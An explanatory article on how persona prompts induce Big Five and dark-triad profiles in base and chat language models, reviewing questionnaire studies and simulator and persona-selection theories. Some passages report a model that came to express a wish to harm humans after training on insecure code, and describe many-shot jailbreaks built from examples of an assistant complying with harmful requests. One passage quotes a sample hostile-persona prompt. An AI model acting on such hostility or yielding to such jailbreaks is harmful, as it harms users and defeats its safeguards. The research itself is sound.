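# Persona prompting and the range of personality profiles in base and chat language models

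## Base models, chat models and how a personality profile is induced

Persona prompting means telling a language model, in its prompt, who to write as. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and writes by picking one token after another. If a description of an anxious introvert precedes a question, the model's answers tend to be anxious and withdrawn. Social scientists use such personas as stand-ins for survey respondents, and AI developers use them as simulated users to test other models.

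A model's training partly determines how many different characters it can produce and how extreme they can be. A base model has learned only to continue text. A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer as a helpful assistant. The two are hard to compare because they need different kinds of prompts and psychologists wrote the usual personality tests for people.

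### From text predictor to assistant

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of the models' training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a stage of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then a shorter stage that extends the model to long documents. At each position the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and training reduces the average of −log p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

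That penalty matters for personality because pretraining text includes insults, confessions and apologies by a vast number of writers. A model that gave rude continuations almost no probability would be penalized heavily whenever a rude line appeared. For this reason, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a base model approximates what people write in a given context, whoever they are.

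Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, changes the training target. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example conversations. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common setup: for the version of the model that answers directly, the loss counts only the tokens in the assistant's turns and masks the rest. The model learns to reply to the user's turns but isn't trained to write them. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The model can also pick up assistant mannerisms from this data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 removed prompts that mentioned a date cutoff, because training on them had produced answers that opened with "As an AI language model".

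Preference training usually follows. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. For the reasoning variant of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs in which the chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a model in the same family about fifty times smaller. Nobody picks a personality, but every chosen answer is in the voice of the same assistant. A last stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct mathematics, code that passes its tests and close adherence to instructions, while another language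 model grades chat answers between 0 and 1.

This material still includes some role play. The reinforcement-learning data came partly from logs of real chatbot use, which contained so much role play that the Olmo team capped each fictional character at ten appearances (one, Natsuki, had appeared 1,284 times). So a chat model may well practise being someone else, but it does so as an assistant fulfilling a request.

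Base and chat models are also less distinct than their names suggest. Olmo 3's middle training stage deliberately includes instruction data and reasoning traces, and *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining on question-and-answer text that already used the separator token of the later chat format. In practice, a "base" model is one that has not gone through post-training, though it may have been trained on examples of assistant behavior.

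### Traits and questionnaires

A personality profile is a set of levels, one for each of several traits. Most work on language models uses the Big Five, the five broad dimensions personality psychologists most often use to describe people. The adjectives below come from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which adapted its list from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg.

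| Trait | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | unimaginative, uncreative, uninquisitive | imaginative, creative, curious |
| Conscientiousness | messy, lazy, irresponsible | orderly, hardworking, responsible |
| Extraversion | silent, timid, gloomy | talkative, bold, cheerful |
| Agreeableness | distrustful, unkind, uncooperative | trustful, kind, cooperative |
| Neuroticism | calm, easygoing, emotionally stable | angry, anxious, emotionally unstable |

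The dark triad adds three socially harmful traits. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, break them down into facets. Machiavellianism covers a cynical view of the world, lack of morality and strategic manipulation. Narcissism covers grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and a sense of superiority. Psychopathy covers impulsivity, thrill-seeking, low empathy and low anxiety. Low agreeableness overlaps with these traits, since Goldberg's markers for it include "dishonest" and "selfish", but it differs from them because a disagreeable person can be very anxious, whereas psychopathy includes low anxiety.

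Researchers often use three questionnaires. The IPIP-NEO has 300 statements, 60 for each Big Five trait. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) covers the same traits with 44 shorter statements, and researchers often use it as a check, since two tests of extraversion should give similar scores. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements. In all three, respondents rate statements about themselves on a scale of agreement or accuracy, normally from 1 to 5.

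### Ways of inducing a profile

The simplest persona prompt is a bare trait instruction. Lee and colleagues used "You are an assistant with high extraversion", replacing "high" with "low" for the opposite trait. This wording keeps the model in the role of an assistant and changes only its temperament. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that Jiang and colleagues used in 2022. They started with a plain statement of the trait, added keywords such as "talkative" and "energetic", and had a language model expand the keywords into a short portrait of a person with that trait.

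Adjective lists allow finer control. Serapio-García and colleagues put qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" before each adjective to set a trait at one of nine levels, then combined the adjectives with one of 50 short biographies about pets, jobs and favourite foods. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) instead uses questionnaire answers to describe a full profile. Its prompt lists 20 Big Five statements with a degree of agreement for each, such as "disagree" for being the life of the party and "agree" for having frequent mood swings. The model is then told to answer a different psychological scale as the person who gave those answers.

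All of these name the trait or come close to it, but a life story does not have to. Kang and colleagues point out that a handful of traits fits an enormous number of people, so two runs from the same short description may fill in the gaps differently and produce two different people. They do not count this as a model error, since the experimenter never said which person was meant. A long first-person narrative narrows the possibilities to roughly one individual. Samples of a real person's speech can do the same, as when the model is given someone's earlier comments in a Reddit thread and writes the next one. However, speech samples give the experimenter less control, because changing the persona from "a bit" disagreeable to "extremely" disagreeable requires finding a more disagreeable speaker.

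The form of the prompt also has to suit the model. Here is one disagreeable character written as a system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation with a chat model:

> You are a distrustful, stingy and uncooperative person. You put yourself first, you assume that other people are after something, and you do not soften what you say. Answer every message as this person would.

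And here is much the same character as a passage for a base model to continue:

> I ran the parts counter at my uncle's garage for eleven years, and I can't remember anyone doing me a kindness without wanting something back later. So when the new lad asked me to take his Saturday shift because his daughter was ill, I said, "

Both texts may fail if they are swapped. A base model treats the first text as the opening of a document, and a likely continuation is another line of instructions or a second character sheet. Plain next-token training doesn't teach it to treat the text as an order. To a chat model, the second text looks like a request to finish or improve a story, and the reply may begin with a compliment on the writing. Chat models receive their input through a chat template, a fixed format with special markers that separate the speakers. Post-training has taught them to produce what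 belongs in the assistant's slot, and they write there even when playing a villain convincingly.

Kang and colleagues dealt with this by giving each kind of model its own format. Their base models received the conversation as plain text, with no instructions, ending on the name of the person due to speak next, and the researchers cut the output off where a new speaker's label began. Their chat models were instructed to continue as the user and write nothing else. This is fair to both kinds of model, but they then differ in prompt as well as training. Using identical wording avoids that problem but puts one kind, usually the base model, at a disadvantage. Neither design is perfect, and the reliability of a comparison between base and chat models depends on which one is chosen.

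### Scoring an item from probabilities

Researchers can score a language model's answer without having the model write one. Serapio-García and colleagues give the model one statement with the answer scale, compute the probability that each of "1" to "5" comes next, and record the most probable option. If a model does not expose its probabilities, they restrict its output to the five options, which gives the same choice. Each statement gets a fresh prompt, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

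Suppose the disagreeable character above meets the statement "I value cooperation over competition", and the model's probabilities are as follows.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The probabilities of the five options add up to only 0.50, because the other half goes to continuations that are not answers. The most probable option is 2, so the item scores 2. A probability-weighted average of the five options would give 2.5. The two scoring rules can give quite different results when a model's probability is spread across several options, and scores from one are not directly comparable with scores from the other.

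Agreeing with some statements, such as "I put my own interests first", indicates low agreeableness, so on a five-point scale the scorer replaces the answer x with 6 − x. If the model's most probable answer is 4, the item scores 2. The trait score is the mean over all of the trait's items after this correction, here (2 + 2) / 2 = 2.0. Without the correction, the mean would be (2 + 4) / 2 = 3.0, and a disagreeable character would look average. Reversed items also offset a respondent's tendency to agree with everything. If a scale has equal numbers of regular and reversed items, answering 5 to every item gives a trait score of 3.

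This method forces a choice among five digits, so it cannot record refusals. When Lee and colleagues let eight post-trained models answer freely, the models refused 53.9 percent of BFI items on average. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 62 percent of the BFI answers, even though the test is meant to measure stable traits.

### Inducible range and default profile

The inducible range of a trait is the median score under the prompt for the highest level minus the median score under the prompt for the lowest. On a scale from 1 to 5, the range can be at most 4. When Serapio-García and colleagues prompted Llama 2-Chat 70B, a chat model from Meta, for extremely low and extremely high agreeableness, the medians were 1.37 and 4.41, a range of 3.04. Each median is taken over 50 runs, one per biography.

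The measured range depends on the model, the prompts and the test, so a small range may just mean that the prompts were weak. It also doesn't show how high or low the scores are. A model that moves between 1.0 and 3.0 has the same range as one that moves between 3.0 and 5.0, though only the first can produce a really unpleasant character. The range is also meaningful only if a model's answers are consistent. Serapio-García and colleagues found the answers of base models too inconsistent and ran the experiment only on chat models, so their method gives no range for base models.

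A model's default profile is the set of trait levels it shows without a persona. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a no-persona condition as its baseline. Naming a trait in the prompt generally raised that trait in the model's dialogue, clearly for openness and neuroticism but less for conscientiousness and agreeableness. One plausible reason is that a polite and careful assistant may already score near the top on the last two, leaving little room for an increase.

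Post-training seems to change a model's default personality. Lee and colleagues found that it raised agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowered extraversion, openness and the dark triad. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral also scored higher than their base versions on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but they scored higher on extraversion and openness too. The two studies used different tests, and the second gave every model a short biography, so its baseline is not strictly a default. The rise in agreeableness and conscientiousness is the more reliable result because it appeared in both studies. However, a change in the default is little evidence of a change in range. Training could raise a model's unprompted agreeableness from 3.2 to 4.3 without changing the lowest and highest levels that a prompt can reach.

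The idea of a default profile doesn't quite fit a base model. Kang and colleagues describe a base model with little context as spreading its probability over a broad set of possible speakers. A questionnaire score taken in that state averages over many speakers and may not describe any one of them.

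## What simulator and persona theories predict

There are several theories of how the same language model can write as an anxious introvert and then as a bully. According to most of them, a persona prompt selects one of many characters that the model learned in pretraining. They differ on what post-training does to those characters, and therefore on how many of them a chat model can still play.

### The model and its characters

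The simulator account separates the model from the characters in its text. The pseudonymous writer janus, who set it out in 2022, compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student sitting an exam, but they aren't at fault when the student gets an answer wrong. Similarly, the network is a general rule for how text continues, and characters arise from that rule. A character may want revenge without the network wanting anything, and the same network also writes the victim's lines.

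janus also drew a conclusion that bears on range: a system trained purely to predict can produce characters with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to its own limit. Improving the predictor makes the cruel and foolish characters more accurate as well as the kind and clever ones. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a wide inducible range in a base model.

According to Kang and colleagues, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that a model that learns to predict text by many authors comes to internally represent the hidden state of whoever is speaking, such as their emotions, beliefs and goals. The training data doesn't label that state, but inferring it helps the model predict the next word.

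Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as role-playing, and added that the role may not be settled yet. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not committed to one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A short persona prompt would likewise leave many characters possible, and which one appears would depend on chance.

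All this applies to chat models, but they also have a default persona. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, developers first prompt a base model to simulate a chatbot, then reward and punish the result until that persona becomes the default identity. The blog essay *janus simulators* describes the friendly assistant that likes the user and a Darth Vader who promises to destroy the user as two masks of the same model.

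### A mixture over speakers

Kang and colleagues write the idea as an equation:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the hidden state of the speaker, including personality. p(z | c) is the probability of each kind of speaker given c, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that such a speaker would say u next. The integral averages p(u | c, z) over all possible speakers, weighted by p(z | c). Generating a line is like drawing a speaker at random from p(z | c) and sampling what that speaker would say next. When the context contains little information about the speaker, p(z | c) is broad and the lines vary a lot.

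A persona prompt changes c, and therefore the speaker weights p(z | c). The inducible range depends both on how far a prompt can shift these weights and on how extreme the available speakers are. A model could contain some vicious speakers and still have a narrow range because no ordinary prompt gives them much weight.

In an ideal base model, the left side of the equation would match what people write. Kang and colleagues say this holds only in the limit of representative data and complete training. Web text is not representative, if only because some people write far more of it than others.

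The theories make a much stronger claim about chat models. Because post-training aims at predictable answers in one consistent voice, they predict that the personality part of the speaker variable z becomes largely independent of the context c, though c still determines things like the speaker's goals. p(z | c) then concentrates on a single speaker, the assistant character, whatever the text says. Taken literally, this means that persona prompts barely work on chat models. The wide range of agreeableness scores from Llama 2-Chat 70B on a questionnaire rules that out. The claim is more plausible when a chat model has to infer who is speaking from a conversation, without being told to take on a personality.

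The equation doesn't show that a model has any notion of people, because one can write any probability distribution as an average over some hidden variable. The theories' substantive claim is that z behaves like a person. One value of z should govern many different answers, persist from one line to the next, and produce traits that tend to go together in people.

### Post-training as evidence about a character

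Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest account of how post-training could change the mixture. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they claim no originality, crediting janus, Andreas, Shanahan and others as forerunners. In their view, pretraining leaves a model with a distribution over personas, including various hypotheses about the character called the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then serves as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses that predicted the trained answer and reducing the weight of those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.

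Their best evidence comes from training that generalizes in unexpected ways. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, it began to express a desire to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century and said there were 38 US states. Marks and colleagues argue that a model infers its own character from what it is trained to do. For example, a person who secretly adds security holes to someone's program is more likely than average to be malicious, so a model trained to write insecure code may become hostile in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

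In a variation on the code experiment, the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, and training on the same answers no longer makes the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. The training data of chat models such as Olmo 3 includes some role play of this kind. On this account, playing a villain on request teaches a model that the assistant character takes on roles when asked. Post-training could therefore make the default character nicer and also make the model respond more strongly to persona prompts.

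### A worked example

To illustrate how these two effects interact with invented numbers, suppose that a hostile persona starts with a probability of 0.10 in a base model and 0.005 in the chat model made from it. The prompt then describes a hostile person. In the base model, such a description is 20 times as likely to come before a hostile speaker as before any other speaker.

The calculation is easiest in odds. The base model's odds start at 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.22, which converts to a probability of 2.22/3.22, or 0.69. The same steps give the other rows.

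| Invented case | Probability before | Strength of the description | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 20 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Chat model, same response to the description | 0.005 | 20 to 1 | 0.09 |
| Chat model that has learned to obey descriptions | 0.005 | 2,000 to 1 | 0.91 |

If both models respond equally to the description, the chat model hardly ever becomes hostile. If the chat model has also learned to treat descriptions as orders, it becomes hostile more reliably than the base model. The hostile persona's starting odds are about 22 times lower in the chat model, so the description must raise those odds about 22 times as much there for the two models to be equally likely to become hostile. Theory alone can't determine whether the lower starting odds or the stronger response has the larger effect in a real model, and the answer may well differ between traits.

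The result should also depend on the kind of persona prompt. "You are a hostile person" is an instruction, so a chat model's training to follow instructions fully applies. A life story or a few lines of someone's earlier speech contains no instruction. A chat model might give such evidence only its ordinary weight, as in the middle row, and stay close to the assistant character. If this is right, chat models should do better than base models when a prompt names the trait and worse when it only implies the trait.

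The measured range also depends on the scoring method. In 100 replies sampled from each model, about 31 from the base model in the first row would come from a persona that isn't hostile, compared with about 9 from the obedient chat model in the last row. A questionnaire scored by the most probable answer would mostly miss this difference, because the hostile persona is the most probable one in both models, so its answer usually gets scored. The same scoring would entirely miss the hostile minority in the middle row. Since a range measured this way mainly reflects which persona is most probable, two models with the same range can differ a lot in how varied their free text is.

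The example extends to persona drift, because whatever a model writes becomes part of the context for its next line. If the obedient chat model starts with a 0.91 probability of the hostile persona and produces a polite reply that is four times as likely from the assistant character as from the hostile one, that probability drops to 0.72. A second such reply lowers it to 0.39. If a base model instead opens with a line that is four times as likely from the hostile character, the probability rises from 0.69 to 0.90. Some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, seem to exploit this effect. One kind shows the model a long run of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues interpret these examples as giving the model overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

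The updating should not be taken too literally, though. Getting from 0.10 to 0.005 requires evidence of only about 22 to 1. If each polite training answer were merely twice as likely from a non-hostile character, five examples would be enough. After strict updating on the 2.2 million examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct, no prompt could elicit a hostile persona. Prompts do elicit unpleasant characters from chat models, so most of the training evidence must affect who the assistant is by default and leave other characters largely intact. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to equate fine-tuning with updating on evidence.

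### Who plays the villain

How intact the other characters are depends on what else post-training has added to the model. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that uses the assistant character as a mask. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism for switching personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to change persona whenever the user seems bored, even if no single persona cares about engagement. This change would look like drift, but the user's mood would cause it, with little influence from the persona prompt.

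Marks and colleagues also consider the possibility that one persona plays another, which is probably the most useful view for persona prompting. When a chat model is given a description of a hostile person, that person might replace the assistant character, or the assistant character might play the part. If the assistant is playing the part, the hostile character can only be as nasty as the assistant is willing to act. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors from unfaithful ones, such as an actor whose Hamlet starts calling for higher pay for actors. An assistant that softens a hostile character's lines would be unfaithful in the same sense.

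Two of their observations give conflicting evidence on whether the assistant character stays in its own slot in the chat template. Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, produced what looked like the metadata of a programming notebook. This is roughly how a base model behaves, which suggests that the character does stay in its slot. In the other observation, a user announces a coin flip in which heads means a harmless probability exercise and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the underlying base model typically gave each outcome about 50 percent.

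One proposed explanation is leakage, in which the assistant character's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps including its other characters. If so, every induced profile would shift towards the assistant, and the range would lose some of its hostile end while keeping its agreeable end. The coin test covers one model and a preference between tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how far a personality trait would shift.

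### An assistant with parts missing

In the persona selection model, training gives the model a good deal of information about the assistant character. nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, also treats the model as a simulator and the assistant as a character it simulates, but thinks the character is badly underwritten. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarize the argument that post-training sets up an incompletely defined fictional assistant, and that patterns from pretraining and from mismatched training examples fill in the rest. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that people chose some of today's assistant traits early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, and that others arose when models filled in details nobody had specified.

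This implies that some traits should be harder to shift than others. Developers want chat models to be helpful and harmless, which correspond most closely to agreeableness and conscientiousness, but they rarely aim for a particular level of extraversion. Extraversion should therefore vary more between chat models and be easier to change with a prompt. The two studies of default profiles partly fit this prediction, since their results differed on extraversion and openness but not on agreeableness and conscientiousness. However, the studies used different tests, which may also explain why their results differed.

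One reader of the essay objected that the assistant character seems more coherent than this, since the traits must be linked somehow if training on insecure code changes so much unrelated behaviour. That's a fair point, although traits can be linked without being well defined. Nostalgebraist's *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, from April 2026, reported that older chat models felt strikingly "mode-collapsed" and that assistant personas seemed to be getting less coherent even as models became more capable. These observations are subjective. If they are correct, p(z | c) was narrower in early chat models than in recent ones, and findings about the range of a 2023 model may not apply to its successors.

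### Patterns without people

All of these accounts talk about characters, which some writers think is a mistake. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), which appeared shortly after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed users by calling itself Sydney, says it is a category error to believe that there is some entity on the other side of a chat. On this view, language models are good at reading and process a text by encoding every word. This is closer to the simulator account than it first appears, since janus also denied that the network is anybody.

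A stronger sceptical view also denies that the model simulates characters. It holds that a persona prompt containing "distrustful" only makes related words and answers more probable. Questionnaires are poor evidence against this view, because a prompt that calls someone distrustful is nearly a paraphrase of an item about trusting other people. A model could therefore score well by matching vocabulary.

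Transfer is better evidence when the training data and the resulting behaviour don't resemble each other. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. The sceptic can more easily explain why training on old bird names brings out old facts, since old texts contain both. It is harder to connect insecure code with a wish to harm humans without some idea of a malicious person. If the sceptic accepts that there are patterns linking how someone talks, what they believe and how they act, the disagreement seems to be about terminology.

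Persona theories also have a weakness here, because they can explain inhuman behaviour as a poor portrayal of a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, began its answer by calling it incorrect, and then reversed itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character with contradictory traits and did it badly. That may be right, but proponents of persona theories need to specify in advance which results their theories could not explain.

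### Predictions

Most of these authors weren't thinking about trait scores, so many entries in the table are inferences from their accounts.

| Account | Base range | Chat range | Traits that resist | Drift | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator account | Wide on every trait, given enough context | Other characters remain reachable behind a strong default | Any that are rare in text or hard to write, pleasant or not | Follows the story, so a new scene can bring a new character | A base model keeps writing agreeable people after a long and clearly hostile context |
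| Mixture over speaker states | Wide, and wider when the context says little | Narrow unless the prompt gives an instruction | Combinations of traits that few people have | Each line is evidence for or against the character | Induced traits move independently of one another |
| Role play | Wide, with a different person in each sample | Wide within the roles the assistant character accepts | Those that the assistant character won't perform | Most likely early, while several characters still fit | Repeated samples from a vague prompt all give the same person |
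| Underspecified assistant | Wide | Widest on traits that developers left undefined | Agreeableness and conscientiousness | The default character shifts easily | The default is equally firm on every trait |
| Persona selection model | Wide | Depends on how strong the prompt's evidence is | Those that training examples contradicted most often | Towards whatever character the conversation supports | No amount of context gets a chat model to produce a character that its base model writes easily |
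| Text patterns only | Wide on questionnaires | Wide on questionnaires | Those with little distinctive vocabulary | The persona fades as its description recedes | A life story without trait words changes answers and actions across unrelated situations |

Nearly every account expects base models to show a wide range of personality profiles, so finding one would do little to distinguish the accounts. They disagree more about what a short persona description produces. Kang and colleagues expect one brief description to yield many different people. *alignment fine tuning is character writing* reports that a base model given a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes, whereas a prompt with the full text of a story produced a character who could respond to situations far removed from the plot. A stereotype can score at the extreme of a trait while showing little of the variety in real people.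 Sampling repeatedly from one short description would show which view is closer to the truth.

Running the same chat model with and without its chat template would help separate two explanations. If post-training mostly changes which character speaks in the assistant's turn, removing the template should restore much of the base model's range. If the assistant character's traits affect all of the model's text, the hostile end of the range should stay weak in both formats. The persona selection model also requires that characters exist in the network before post-training begins. The evidence for this varies by trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that an internal direction for evil formed early in the pretraining of Olmo 3, while one for humour had barely emerged by the end.

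Drift is the hardest prediction to test, because several accounts expect it for different reasons. Kang and colleagues concede that base models can lose track of a speaker's state in a long context, so even a model with no strong default may not hold a character. A chat model would probably return to the assistant character. Ko and Geiping's results are consistent with this. They had copies of the same chat model talk to each other for 20 turns. Conversations from different models started out alike but ended with style and content specific to each model, even when the researchers assigned neutral roles. However, their measure doesn't separate personality from other writing habits. A better test would give a chat model a hostile persona and a base model an equally hostile life story, then check whether the chat model moves towards its own default while the base model drifts in no consistent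 direction.

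## Setting Big Five levels on questionnaires

Most attempts to measure the range of personality profiles that prompting can induce use questionnaires, which give a number for every trait and are easy to repeat. The gap between base and chat models looks very large on these tests, but it is less clear how much of it comes from personality and how much from the ability to fill in a questionnaire.

### Early experiments

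In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) studied GPT-2, a small base model from OpenAI, and BERT, a Google model trained to fill in blanks rather than predict the next token. Neither model had instruction training. The researchers rewrote a 50-item Big Five test so that such models could complete it. "I am the life of the party" became "I am {blank} the life of the party", with five adverbs from "never" to "always" as the possible answers. They took the most probable adverb as the model's answer.

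Before each test item, the researchers placed some context, which was either another test item with its answer filled in, one of 1,119 self-descriptions from Reddit, or a self-description by one of 404 people who had taken the test. With test items as context, scores tended to move in the expected direction, and the correlation between expected and actual change was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. Part of this effect was copying, because the item in the context also appeared in the test. Adjusting for this lowered the correlations to 0.25 and 0.40. With the test-takers' self-descriptions as context, the models' scores correlated with those people's scores at up to 0.48.

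BERT seemed to have a wide range, with scores on conscientiousness and emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) running from nearly the bottom to nearly the top of a sample of about a million people. Its scores on all five traits reached below the tenth percentile, but high agreeableness was hard to produce.

However, these are the lowest and highest scores from as many as 1,119 contexts, and the scoring rules probably exaggerate them. Eight of the ten emotional stability items count against the trait, so a model would score 8 out of 40 (around the 9th percentile) by answering "always" to everything and 32 (around the 93rd) by answering "never". The same answers would score 24 and 16 on agreeableness, both below the human average of about 28. A context that only made "always" or "never" more likely could therefore produce much of this pattern even if the model had no personality.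 The correlations suggest that some of the change in scores was real, but they don't show how much.

In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested which of three persona prompts worked best on GPT-3.5, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The prompts were a bare label ("You are a/an X person"), three words per trait found by automatic search, and a portrait the model itself had written from trait keywords. The table gives the score for the trait each prompt was meant to raise, on a 120-item test scored from 1 to 5.

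| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.58 | 3.12 |
| Bare label | 4.12 | 4.96 | 4.58 | 4.46 | 2.83 |
| Searched words | 4.08 | 5.00 | 4.54 | 4.50 | 2.75 |
| Portrait | 4.54 | 4.92 | 4.58 | 5.00 | 3.75 |

The label raised conscientiousness and extraversion as much as the portrait did. But a model told that it was neurotic scored slightly lower on neuroticism than one told nothing. Portraits also changed traits they weren't meant to change. For example, the agreeable portrait raised conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.75. The questionnaire comparison covered only raising traits, so these scores show only the upper ends of a range.

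Jiang and colleagues also gave the test, without a persona, to three models that had no instruction training. They judged consistency by the standard deviation of a trait's item scores, which averages about 1 in people. One of the models, BART, had a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.00 on openness. A model gets those numbers if it picks the same end of the scale for every item, because half the items are reverse-scored and its scores are then half 1s and half 5s.

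They concluded that stable personality appears only in instruction-tuned models, but not all their figures fit this. GPT-3.5 had a standard deviation of 1.76 on openness, while the base model GPT-NeoX had 1.24. They gave the persona prompts only to GPT-3.5, so the experiment doesn't measure the range of the other models.

### Checking that the scores mean something

The most thorough study of this kind is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, which Serapio-García and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Before trying to change any scores, they checked whether the scores measured anything. They tested six base models and twelve instruction-trained models. Each model took two Big Five tests and eleven shorter scales on subjects such as aggression, mood and creativity, 419 items in all.

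Every model answered the full set 1,250 times. The prompts combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of wording the answer scale, and each combination stood in for one respondent. The variation was necessary because reliability statistics depend on differences between respondents. One of these statistics is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

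Here k is the number of items. If answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the answers rise and fall together, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. A long test can have a high alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated. For example, 60 items of equal variance with an average correlation of 0.1 give an alpha of 0.87. The researchers required an alpha of at least 0.70.

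They also checked whether the two Big Five tests agreed, for example whether respondents who scored high on extraversion in one test also scored high on it in the other. The table shows alpha for conscientiousness on the longer test and the average agreement across all five traits.

| Model family and size | Alpha, base | Alpha, instruction-trained | Agreement, base | Agreement, instruction-trained |
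|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| PaLM 62B | −0.55 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

An alpha of 0.07 on 60 items corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.001, so the base Llama models' answers were close to random with respect to the trait. Answers from a model ten times larger were no less random.

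A good test should distinguish between traits as well as agree with other tests of the same trait. In Llama 2-Chat 13B, matching traits correlated at 0.82 across the two tests, but non-matching traits still correlated at 0.54. This model's scores may therefore partly measure how likeable the respondent seems overall. GPT-4o did better, with correlations of 0.90 for matching traits and 0.42 for non-matching ones.

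### How far the scores move

The researchers then tried to set trait levels in the twelve instruction-trained models. They expanded Goldberg's list of trait adjectives to 104 and used it to describe nine levels of each trait. For extraversion, level 4 describes someone "a bit silent, a bit timid", level 7 uses the plain adjectives ("talkative, bold, active"), and level 9 puts "extremely" before each. They combined each of the 45 profiles (five traits at nine levels) with 50 biographies to make 2,250 prompts, and gave the 300-item test after each prompt.

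The study used a rank correlation to test whether scores followed the targets. It equals 1 when every higher target gives a higher score, however small the increase. Eleven of the twelve models averaged 0.80 or more, and Llama 2-Chat 7B averaged about 0.75. But the correlation can be high even when scores cover a very narrow range. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.86 on conscientiousness while its median score moved only from 2.57 to 3.42.

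The next table therefore shows the range over which prompts could move each trait, out of a possible 4. The last column comes from a harder experiment, in which each prompt set all five traits to an extreme at once.

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness | Average | Average, all traits set at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.45 | 1.75 | 2.27 | 2.04 | 1.54 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
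| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.55 | 3.05 | 2.97 | 2.70 | 2.83 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 3.57 | 3.38 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 3.15 | 2.18 |
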